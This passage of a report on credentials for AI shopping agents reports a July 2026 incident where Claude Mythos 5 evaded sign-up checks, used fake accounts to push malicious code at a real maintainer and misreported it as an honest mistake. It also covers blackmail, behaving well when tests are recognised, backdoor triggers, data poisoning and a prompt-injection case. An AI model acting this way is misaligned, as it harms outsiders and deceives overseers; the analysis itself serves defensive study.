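- Each model's rate lies 0.10 from the average, so the difference between the models accounts for 0.10² = 0.01.
- The model therefore explains 0.01 / 0.1275, or about 8%, of the variance.

The other 92% is variation among sales by agents that run the same model. A company that makes 1,000 purchases can still expect 50 breaches instead of 150 if it buys only from sellers that run A. But the café owner is buying one machine, and an honest sale is the most likely outcome with either model, so the model's name helps set a starting expectation but is little help in predicting this deal.

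FIRE would not capture this distinction. If a breach scores −1 and an honest sale +1, a long record of sales gives the rule for model A a value of 0.9 and a strength of about 0.9. The strength measures how closely past ratings agree, and they agree mainly because most sales are honest whichever model the seller runs.

Real differences between models can be smaller than in this example. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models for cheating in cybersecurity exercises and found rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to the technology news site The Decoder. If the five models were equally common, which one was running would explain only about 0.5% of the variance in cheating.

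### The July test of Claude Mythos 5

Another AISI test, run in July 2026, found a much larger difference. A model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and some safety filters off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In 10 of them, an agent acted without permission against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models in none of their combined 44 runs.

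XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst run in detail. After trying permitted methods and failing, Mythos 5 concluded that its target got software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and chose a project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. It evaded GitHub's sign-up checks, submitted a change containing malicious code, and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve it. When a reviewer objected, it called the problem an "honest mistake" and pretended to fix it while trying to put the malicious code back.

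The maintainer never accepted the change, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

### What the replays changed

Researchers at the institute then tried to find out what would have stopped the model (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary and works from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, so nothing it did could reach the internet. In separate trials, they asked it directly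 about the maintainer.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16, it attacked in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap. Either way, an issuer can't rely on a model's answers to certify how it will act.

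These replays measure the effect of the setting as well as the model. Adding one section reduced the attack rate of the same weights from 100% to 12%. The effect also varies between models. Anthropic studied four earlier incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name. In replays, clues that nobody had authorised the attack made Opus 4.7 much less likely to proceed. Mythos 5, which had caused another incident, stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

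### Two tests of the same models

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated exercises and counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic ran its own simulation of an exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and counted severely harmful actions.

| Model | Järviniemi and colleagues: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: took a severely harmful action |
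|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | About 80% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | About 30% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | About 30% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Not reported |

If the eight models were equally common, model identity would explain about 35% of the variance in the institute's results. Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra account for most of this. Among the other six models, identity would explain about 4%. A model credential may therefore be more useful for avoiding a few unusually bad models than for choosing among the rest.

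Both tests found Mythos 5 the worst of the three models they share, but their results for the other two differ. Opus 5 misbehaved in 1% of runs in one test and about 30% in the other. The tests count different actions, so both figures could be right, but a buyer who took v from one test would be badly wrong under the conditions of the other. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in the 100 exercises, but it often continued the attack in the replays, which began with the attack already under way. In the exercises it usually held back because of a practical obstacle, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier.

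### Better conduct or better test-taking

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, which Anthropic attributes to improved training. It found that more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning that had let Mythos 5 treat real targets as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues, however, cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised that their conduct was being tested. The newer models raised the possibility of a test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs.

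Suppose a model misbehaves at 10% of real opportunities but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 1%. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports a gap of this kind in Claude Opus 4, which had the opportunity to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it stated that it was in a test.

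GPT-6 Astra's 32%, by contrast, may be too high. In 89% of its runs, the model correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have held back if it had thought a real person was at risk.

Developers' own tests have missed serious problems too. Before the incidents, Anthropic's system card described Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. In the institute's exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8, although Opus 4.8 frequently ran out of space for its reasoning and might otherwise have attacked more. Anthropic later acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning. It had never run an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

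In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", because the incidents had made the company less certain. An issuer that had signed the earlier rating into a credential would have had to replace the credential, even for a model whose weights had not changed.

### One set of weights in several products

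Products with the same weights hash can also behave differently. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two products built on the same model. Fable 5, the version for general use, has safeguards that pass requests on some topics to Claude Opus 4.8. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but an honest provider can therefore sell "Fable 5" and sometimes deliver an answer from other weights. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that the November versions again differ only in their safeguards.

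Anthropic judged that Fable 5's cybersecurity filters would have blocked all three of the earlier incidents it studied in depth, including the one that Mythos 5 caused. A buyer that identified the seller's model by its weights alone couldn't tell whether those filters were on.

Operators also change a model's behaviour through the system prompt. Anthropic found weaknesses in how Mythos 5 handled some child-safety topics and largely fixed them by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat service. A company that runs the same model with its own prompt may not get that protection. Agents in Nguyen and Husain's federation usually followed even a tampered prompt, though this varied by model.

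Good conduct in one respect also doesn't guarantee it in another. Mythos 5, the worst model in the July test, had achieved the best result so far on an outside benchmark of resistance to prompt injection. Opus 5.5 never attacked an outsider in the institute's exercises. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, when tested as an agent without its production safeguards, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model tested. The café owner has more to fear from a dealer's dishonest instructions than from an unprompted attack, so the refusal rate is the more relevant result, and it counts against Opus 5.5. FIRE's rules can reflect such differences because each one covers a single aspect of service, such as honesty, but a general "trust level" for a model can't.

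### Conduct hidden in known weights

Even if the dealer changes nothing, the model may behave in ways that no test has revealed. Someone who controls its training can plant a trigger, an input that sets off behaviour the model otherwise never shows. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes an early demonstration, in which an image-recognition network was trained to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever the sign had a particular sticker on it.

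Testing may be unable to find such a trigger, even in principle. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that the trigger can be a digital signature. The altered model misbehaves only when its input contains a signature made with the attacker's private key. A tester who can only send inputs and read the answers can't feasibly find any input on which it differs from the clean model. Finding one would be as hard as forging a signature, so the signature schemes that protect the dealer's credentials can also be used to hide a trigger from an auditor.

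Language models can acquire triggers too. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Training the models against examples of the behaviour taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid it from further tests.

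An attacker may not need to control the training, because developers collect much of their training text from the internet, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 planted documents were enough to plant a trigger in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The trigger only made the models output gibberish, and planting a subtle deception may be harder. A developer that didn't know its training data had been poisoned would sign the model's hash in good faith.

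Further training is easier to detect, because it changes the weights and therefore the hash. But an operator can put the further training in an adapter and load it alongside the original weights. The original file keeps its hash, so a verifier that doesn't also check for adapters will accept the altered model. Further training can also have effects the operator doesn't expect. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions.

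Ordinary testing finds only the behaviour it happens to trigger. If a trigger occurs by chance in one conversation in a million, 10,000 test conversations have about a 1% chance of including it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment that shows up everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. But it lists as a limitation that misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

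### Test results as credentials

The café owner's agent might do better with a signed test result than with a model's name, since a result at least concerns conduct. But a developer could test a careful version of its model and sell a different one, or simply make up the score. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed *Attestable Audits* to prevent this. Their method runs the test in a trusted execution environment:

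1. The developer supplies the weights and the auditor supplies the test. Neither has to show its material to the other.
2. The protected machine hashes the weights, the test and the program that runs it.
3. It runs the test and signs a report containing the score and the hashes.
4. A customer later asks the seller's server for its own attestation report and checks that the weights have the same hash.

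Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran typical benchmarks on Llama 3.1, one of Meta's open models. Imamura's more recent design similarly ties results to attested material and can also cover a secret system prompt. Keeping the test questions secret is also useful, because a developer that knew them could train its model to answer them.

The certificate adds proof that these weights got this score on this test, so nobody has to trust the developer's report or the auditor's word that it tested the right file. It is still open to the attacks on trusted hardware, so it is weaker evidence if the developer runs the audit on its own machine. It also doesn't improve a poor test. An attested version of Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5 would have given the same reassuring result with stronger proof.

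According to UK AISI, capability tests measure what a model can do, while alignment tests must establish whether it will misbehave when it has the chance, which is a much harder problem. Some tests also find no difference between models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models for sabotage of safety research and confirmed no cases. A certificate of that result would be favourable evidence about each model but wouldn't help a buyer choose between them.

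The size of a test also limits what its score can establish. The institute ran Opus 5.5 through its exercises 300 times and saw no attempt to deliver malicious code. If the runs were independent, that would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1% on similar tasks. But the institute ran each of 100 scenarios three times, so the real limit is somewhat higher. The result sets no limit for unrelated tasks, such as those involving used espresso machines. The researchers note that their findings from cybersecurity exercises may not extend to other settings.

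A more useful certificate would describe the dealer's own agent. An auditor could load the model, any adapter, and the dealer's system prompt and safeguards onto a protected computer, then conduct 200 trial sales of machines with known faults. If the agent disclosed the fault in 190 of them, its average rating on FIRE's scale would be 0.9. That number could serve as v for this agent, and the certificate would stop applying if the dealer changed any of these parts. The auditor would have to make its trial buyers hard to tell from real ones, because the dealer's prompt could instruct the agent to be honest with anyone who seems to be testing it.

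## Agent credentials and signed mandates in payment systems

Payment companies want to know who is behind an agent and to limit how much it can spend. These aims are more modest than predicting how a seller's agent will behave, which a test score can help a buyer do. Agent credentials have come furthest in the payment industry, where Visa and Mastercard both have schemes that register shopping agents and let online shops check their signatures. Most of these schemes protect shops and card companies from the buyer's agent. The same records give the café owner only partial protection against the seller's agent.

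### Know your agent

Before a bank opens an account, it has to establish who the customer is by checking identity documents, or a company's registration and owners. Banks call this "know your customer" (KYC), and they can close an account later if they find a problem. "Know your agent" (KYA) applies the same idea to software. Somebody checks the person or company behind an agent, then gives the agent a credential that a shop can verify.

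*KYAPay Token* (Agarwal and Jones, 2026) describes a procedure much like the bank's. KYAPay is a credential format from the payment company Skyfire, and its current draft dates from November 2026. An issuer carries out KYC checks on a person, or similar checks on a business, then signs a token that identifies the person or organisation the agent acts for, the platform that hosts the agent, and the agent itself. A second kind of token lets the agent pay by card, bank transfer or cryptocurrency without exposing the account details. Issuers sign payment tokens only for people and businesses they have checked, so KYAPay rules out anonymous payment. *Using KYAPay Tokens* (Agarwal, Jones and Thumma, 2026) explains how bot-blocking software could use the tokens to check whether a verified human authorised an agent.

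Issuers can also check sellers, so the dealer's sales agent could present a KYA token. The café owner would learn that an issuer had checked the dealer's business, which makes the dealer easier to trace after a fraud. But like a bank's KYC check, this check doesn't establish whether the dealer sells good espresso machines. The model is also not one of the three identities that the issuer verifies.

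KYAPay's privacy rule also limits how a trust model can use the tokens. An issuer must give each shop a different identifier for the same combination of customer, platform and agent, and keep it unchanged until one of the three changes. A shop can therefore build interaction trust from its own dealings. But two shops can't tell that they are rating the same customer without the issuer's help, so they can't easily exchange witness reports. If issuers treated sellers the same way, the dealer's buyers couldn't pool their complaints either.

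A rival framework, KYA-OS, comes from the identity company Vouched, which gave it to an industry body in March 2026. It uses decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials, as do several published designs for agent IDs. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) lists three levels of compliance. Level 1 relies on existing login identifiers, level 2 adds signed delegation and revocation, and level 3 adds permanent audit records. A shop needs to know an agent's level because level 1 doesn't guarantee revocation.

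### Signed web requests

Before a shop can check any of these credentials, its website has to distinguish a shopping agent from other automated traffic. Websites usually go by the name a program gives for itself, which anyone can copy, or by its internet address, which may belong to a cloud company with thousands of customers. Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, uses signatures instead. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the procedure:

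1. The operator publishes a public key at a web address it controls.
2. The agent signs part of each request it sends to a website, and includes that address.
3. The website fetches the key from the address and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the website can recognise the address on later visits, and allow, slow down or block its requests.

The address is the agent's identifier, so the operator can replace a key without losing its record.

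Meunier works at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google. They acknowledge that a valid signature proves that someone with a key from that address signed the request, but not who operates the agent, whether it is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator can also abandon one address and set up another, so Web Bot Auth alone has the weakness that Friedman and Resnick found in markets where new names are free. Meunier and Major intend it for honest operators who want websites to recognise them. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a related draft, adds a file in which the operator can state the agent's identity and purpose, but these are also the operator's own claims.

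Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both add registration. According to Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce*, an agent's public key must be in a directory, and each network initially hosts one for its own agents. Cloudflare can check requests for a shop by looking up the key, confirming that the signature is valid and in date, and rejecting any request that reuses a random number from an earlier one. It also reads a tag that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. In Lohe and Allen's example, the signature is valid for an hour and covers the website's name and the page's location, but not the contents of an order.

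A Visa agent can send further information with the request, including whether the customer already has an account with the shop and, optionally, payment details, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The signature check shows that the key belongs to an agent Visa has approved. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* overstates this when it tells merchants that the check ensures that a request "comes from a trustworthy source", because that also depends on how carefully Visa vets agents. Mastercard's scheme also registers agents when they join, according to a summary by Legal Context Protocol, and gives them payment tokens to use in place of card numbers.

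This table compares these checks with a bank's.

| Scheme | Who vets the customer or operator | What the vetted party gets | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account | The bank | An account | The bank |
| KYAPay | The token's issuer | A signed token | The issuer, by refusing to sign new ones |
| Visa and Mastercard | The payment network | A place for the agent's key in a directory | The network, by removing the key |
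| Web Bot Auth alone | Nobody | Nothing; the operator publishes its own key | The operator |

Withdrawing a key may not take effect immediately. Cloudflare keeps copies of the keys it has fetched, so an agent could keep using a removed key until Cloudflare updates its copy.

### Mandates

A registered agent may still buy something its user didn't ask for. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this with mandates, which are signed records of a user's permission. Mandates resemble South and colleagues' delegation tokens, but their formats are designed for shopping.

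AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that preventing prompt injection, in which hidden instructions take over an agent, is infeasible, and it treats every language model as a potential attacker. The protocol therefore limits what an agent can do regardless of whether the agent is trustworthy. Ordinary code must perform every check, even at a shop that uses a language model to talk to customers. Shops may also choose to deal only with agents they trust, but AP2 leaves that to other protocols.

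Each purchase has two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the payment method, and goes to the companies that handle the money. Either can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent hasn't found yet, and a closed one authorises a particular cart.

The limits can specify:

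- which shops the agent may use
- which items it may buy, by product number, and how many
- the lowest and highest amount it may pay
- which cards or accounts it may use
- the dates on which it may pay
- how often it may reuse the mandate, and the total it may spend

A company that receives a mandate with a type of limit its software doesn't recognise must treat the mandate as having failed its check. This prevents an agent from getting around a new type of limit by taking the mandate to a shop with old software.

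Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification compatible with AP2, arranges the signatures in three layers. The user's card issuer gives the user's device a signed credential that lasts about a year. The device signs the user's limits, which last between a day and 30 days when the agent shops alone. The agent then signs the details of one purchase, and that signature lasts about five minutes. Software checks the amount, payee and shop. The brand, colour and size are only informational, so a mandate for "black, size 9" won't by itself stop an agent from buying brown shoes in size 7.

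### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose the café owner wants a pair of non-slip shoes for a barista and tells the shopping agent to buy a particular model once it costs $120 or less. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current version, the purchase could go like this:

1. The agent prepares two open mandates. The checkout mandate lists one shop, one product number and a quantity of one. The payment mandate sets a maximum of $120 and contains the hash of the checkout mandate, so nobody can use it for another order. Both contain the agent's public key and expire after a week.
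2. The owner's phone displays these limits in an ordinary program that no language model controls. The owner approves them with a fingerprint, and the phone signs both mandates.
3. Two days later the price falls to $115. The shop prepares a cart with the item, the price and the return policy, and signs it.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates that contain the hash of this cart.
5. The owner's digital wallet receives the open and closed payment mandates. It checks the signatures and confirms that $115 is within the limit. The wallet may also send the mandates to the card network, which makes the same checks. The agent then receives a payment token for this purchase.
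6. The agent gives the shop the token and the checkout mandates. The shop confirms that the cart is the one it signed and that the shoes are on the list.
7. The shop's payment processor checks that the payment mandate matches the cart, then takes the money. The shop and the processor each sign a receipt.

The procedure is shorter when the customer is present. The customer sees the finished cart and signs the closed mandates directly, so the agent needs no authority of its own.

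If something goes wrong, the records can establish who agreed to what.

| Record | Who signs it | Dispute it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Web request | The agent's operator | Whether the visit came from this agent |
| Cart | The shop | What the shop offered, and at what price |
| Open mandates | The owner's phone | What the owner authorised the agent to buy |
| Closed mandates | The shopping agent | Whether the agent accepted this cart |
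| Checkout receipt | The shop | Whether the shop accepted the order |
| Payment receipt | The payment processor | Whether the payment went through |

These signatures settle questions of fact, provided nobody has stolen the keys. The card network's rules and the law still determine who bears the loss. AP2 also allows a weaker arrangement in which the agent's provider, rather than the user's phone, signs the open mandates. If the user then denies having approved a purchase, the evidence comes from the company whose agent made it.

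No signature in the table shows that the shoes arrived or that they matched their description.

### When the agent buys the wrong shoes

Suppose the same shop sells a similar shoe for $110 whose ordinary sole is dangerous on a wet kitchen floor. A supplier has added false text to this shoe's product page, telling shopping agents that it has replaced the non-slip model.

If the agent reads this text after the owner has signed, the item limit protects the owner. The agent puts the wrong shoes in the cart, but an honest shop refuses the order because the shoes' product number isn't on the list. The limit works like the permission rules in Nguyen and Husain's experiment.

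The result is different if the agent reads the text while it is preparing the mandate. It then lists the wrong product number, and the owner sees a plausible name for a kitchen shoe and approves it. All the later checks pass:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the web request come from a registered agent? | Yes |
| Did the owner approve the mandate? | Yes |
| Is the product on the list? | Yes, because the agent listed the wrong one |
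| Is $110 within the $120 limit? | Yes |
| Is the payee the shop in the mandate? | Yes |
| Do the mandates match the signed cart? | Yes |

Hardware attestation of the agent's model would pass too, because nobody has changed the model. The purchase would also pass if the mandate had no product list, since AP2 doesn't require one.

The item limit has another weakness, because the shop that must check it also profits from the sale. The wallet and the card network receive only the payment mandate, which keeps the customer's shopping private but prevents them from seeing which shoes are in the cart. A dishonest shop could therefore ignore the list and still get paid. The mismatch would be discovered only in a dispute, when someone compared both mandates. AP2 allows a shop to have its payment processor do the check instead, and the processor has less to gain from a wrong sale. A card network could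 require this for risky categories of goods.

The spending limit keeps the owner from losing more than $120 on one purchase. But a hijacked agent might try to use the same mandate for several orders, and three pairs would cost $330. AP2 forbids an agent to present a mandate again unless the shop or payment company has rejected the previous attempt. To enforce this rule, AP2 relies mainly on ordinary code that guards the agent's signing key. Payment companies may reject a repeated use, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

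**Confirmation.** A shop that isn't sure what the agent's owner wants can require the owner to approve the final cart. This helps if the owner can tell from the cart's description that the shoes are wrong. South and colleagues' warning about too many approval requests applies here too.

**Refunds.** Suppose an agent buys the wrong item in 2% of orders, and each mistake costs $110. The average loss is $2.20 per order. If customers can return 80% of these items for $10 in postage, the average loss falls to

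0.02 × (0.8 × $10 + 0.2 × $110) = $0.60

An ordinary return policy therefore removes almost three-quarters of the loss in this example, even though it does nothing to prevent the mistake.

### Mandates and the espresso machine

The café owner's original purchase is harder to protect. Shoes have product numbers, but every used espresso machine is different, so the owner can't list the right one before the agent has found it. Either the owner approves the particular machine, or the mandate limits only the price and perhaps the seller, in which case the owner could still lose up to the price limit of $2,000.

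The signed cart could be more useful than the mandate. AP2 doesn't prescribe what a cart contains, so the shopping agent could refuse to pay until the dealer includes the statement "boiler free of cracks". If the boiler is cracked, the dealer can't deny having made the claim. A promise in the chat would leave no such record unless the agents signed their messages. The signed claim strengthens deterrence by making it more likely that a cheating dealer has to pay, provided the dealer has the money.

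Receipts could also improve the signed references behind FIRE's certified reputation. A buyer's agent could give more weight to a rating that comes with a payment receipt, because the receipt shows that somebody paid. The dealer could still buy from itself under another name, but it would have to pay the processor's fee each time. With a fee of 3%, a fake sale of $110 would cost $3.30, far more than a whole fake reputation typically costs on ERC-8004.

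### How far adoption has gone

Much of the evidence of adoption consists of announcements by the companies involved. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and said that more than 60 firms supported the launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. A firm can declare support without processing any mandates. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards.

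Visa announced its protocol in October 2025, and the first specifications apply only to its own network. Lohe and Allen report that American Express will also build on Web Bot Auth. Mastercard announced *Verifiable Intent* in March 2026 and promised to add the system to Agent Pay "in the coming months". Agarwal and Jones refer to early production deployments of KYAPay, while the KYA-OS announcement mentions only early demonstrations.

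UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, a set of rules from August 2026 for using AP2 with a wider shopping protocol, has each shop declare its support for mandates in a public file. Researchers could collect these files to count the shops that accept mandates, although the count would include shops that have never received one. Mandates apply only if both the shop and the shopping service support them.

Consumer behaviour has changed less than the announcements might suggest. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, cites a 4,700% rise in visits to US shops from generative AI services in the year to July 2025, but from a tiny starting point. Most of these visits came from people using AI to research products, and they were less likely than other visits to end in a purchase. In August 2026 Loosemore described agents as beginning to pay on their own "at the margins".

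Specifications and counts of supporters can't show whether mandates reduce fraud, but a card network could test this by comparing dispute rates for agents' purchases with and without mandates. It would have to compare purchases at similar prices from similar shops, because shops that adopt a security system early may have fewer disputes anyway. It should also count wrong purchases separately from unauthorised ones, because mandates might reduce the number of customers who deny authorising a payment but have little effect on the number who receive the wrong item.

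### Payment networks as gatekeepers

Cloudflare plans a setting that lets every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard past a website's bot defences. If many shops switch it on, the two networks will have a lot of influence over which shopping agents people can use. A start-up whose agent isn't registered with either network would have to get past defences that its competitors skip. People who run an agent on their own computer might never be able to register it. A network could also favour its partners or set terms that suit its own cards.

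The network decides whose key goes into its directory, even though the underlying standards are open. Visa says it is working with several standards bodies, and Web Bot Auth lets a website recognise an agent without registration or an earlier agreement. An open format lets anyone write a valid signature, but a shop has little reason to investigate thousands of unknown operators itself.

AP2 offers a better answer by letting a bank or wallet company give the user a credential, which the user can then use to sign mandates for any number of agents. The shop relies on the credential's issuer to ensure that the user gave consent, so it doesn't need to know the company behind each agent. The issuer becomes a gatekeeper instead, but customers already depend on banks to pay by card, and they can change banks without changing their shopping agent. AP2 also lets the agent's company sign for the user,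 but then each shop needs a list of companies it trusts, which brings back the original problem.

Competition among issuers would help too. Agarwal and Jones compare KYAPay's issuers to the certification authorities that vouch for websites. If shops accepted tokens from a dozen issuers, no single issuer could exclude an agent. But an issuer that competes for customers may be tempted to make its checks quicker and less thorough.

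### Agents that look like ordinary customers

All these schemes depend on agents declaring themselves, and many won't. Loosemore points out that an agent can run in the user's own browser, with the user's login and cookies, so the shop sees what looks like an ordinary customer. Software that looks for unusual behaviour may sometimes detect such an agent, but it can't reliably establish whether the customer authorised a purchase. Web Bot Auth doesn't solve this, because operators can choose not to sign their requests and website owners decide how to treat unsigned ones.

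Shops can give signed requests faster access, which encourages honest operators to declare their agents. But a fraudster with stolen login details gains more by posing as the account's owner than by declaring an agent.

Loosemore therefore recommends controls that apply whether or not a visitor is an agent: spending limits, a fresh confirmation before unusual or irreversible actions, receipts, and a way to undo the result. A valid login should count as evidence that someone controls the account, but not that a person clicked "buy". The confirmation also has to reach the customer through something the agent can't operate. If it appears in the same browser window, the agent can approve it. A fingerprint on a separate phone is much harder for the agent to supply, though the customer still has to notice if the order is wrong.

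## The record of older certificate schemes

Visa and Mastercard began registering shopping agents so recently that nobody knows how well registration keeps fraudsters out. Websites and software have carried certificates since the 1990s, so researchers have been able to count how many holders were dishonest.

### Seals that attracted the wrong sites

In the late 1990s, websites began to display seals from organisations, the best known being TRUSTe, that vouched for how the sites treated customers' data. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with a seal deserved more trust than others. It covered about half a million popular sites, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board Edelman sat. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the site's downloads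 on a test machine and looked for spyware.

| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 (2.5%) |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. They still did worse when Edelman controlled for site popularity, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which can fail the tests in more ways.

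A seal should raise a buyer's trust only if honest sites are more likely to have one than dishonest sites. In these data, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. The seal attracted the applicants it should keep out, which economists call adverse selection. Sites with dubious practices need to reassure buyers more than famous shops do, and a lax issuer will sell them a seal.

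TRUSTe had little reason to be strict, because it charged members up to $7,999 a year and lost a fee with every rejection. It relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. It had revoked two certifications in ten years. Users had sent it 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and it had not required any member to change anything as a result.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's finding, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. These figures are compatible with Edelman's because TRUSTe's rules covered privacy policies, while SiteAdvisor measured junk mail and spyware. A member could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking the rules. But visitors took the seal as a sign of general good conduct, and a buyer's agent could misread a model credential in the same way.

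TRUSTe's membership also became less trustworthy over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. The 3.4% figure is lower than the 5.4% figure apparently because it includes members outside the half-million popular sites. Edelman applied each site's latest rating to all earlier years, so the trend reflects who joined and left, not changes in members' behavior. The suggested explanation is that reputable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which worse sites could exploit until users noticed.

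BBBOnLine was stricter. It required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, an association that handles complaints about firms, and to have a satisfactory record there. Its members did better than average, though with only three failures the difference could be due to chance. The checks were also slow, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 of these seals when Edelman wrote. It later closed the programme to new applicants. A less demanding seal from the same organisation had about 50,000 members, who were somewhat less trustworthy.

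### Phishing sites with valid certificates

An ordinary website certificate makes a much narrower claim than a privacy seal. It confirms that the applicant controls a web address, which is true even of a fraudster who has registered a lookalike address.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis on Practices of Certificate Authorities in the HTTPS Phishing Ecosystem*, matched 8.8 million reported phishing pages against 2.1 billion certificates. They excluded certificates that the attacker had probably not applied for, such as those for pages on free hosting services, which left 3.4 million certificates for about 528,000 phishing domains. Two free, automated certificate authorities had issued 91.6% of these certificates. Authorities had revoked only 1.15% of the certificates that had not yet expired.

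Kim and colleagues also posed as phishers. They obtained 20 certificates from seven authorities and three resellers and used them on copies of a financial company's login page, at random addresses where nobody was likely to find them. Of each seller's two sites, they reported one to the issuer and the other only to Google's list of dangerous sites.

| Issuer | Reply to the report | Revoked the reported certificate? |
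|---|---|---|
| Comodo group (three sellers) | 16 hours to 3.5 days | No, after 11 months |
| DigiCert group (four sellers) | 1 to 5 hours | Yes, in about a day |
| Let's Encrypt | About an hour | No |
| Go Daddy | None | No, after 11 months |
| GlobalSign | About an hour | Yes, after 17 days |

Only GlobalSign revoked the certificate that Kim and colleagues had reported to Google alone. The researchers then bought pyp-al.com, a domain that phishers had used before and that Google had already listed as dangerous. All ten certificate sellers issued a certificate for it without asking any questions.

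Two certificates per seller is weak evidence about any one company. Go Daddy, for example, ignored the report but had revoked 19% of its unexpired certificates in the larger data set, far more than any other big issuer. Speed also matters, because a typical phishing site lasts about 62 hours. DigiCert's response would have protected some victims, but GlobalSign's would have come two weeks too late.

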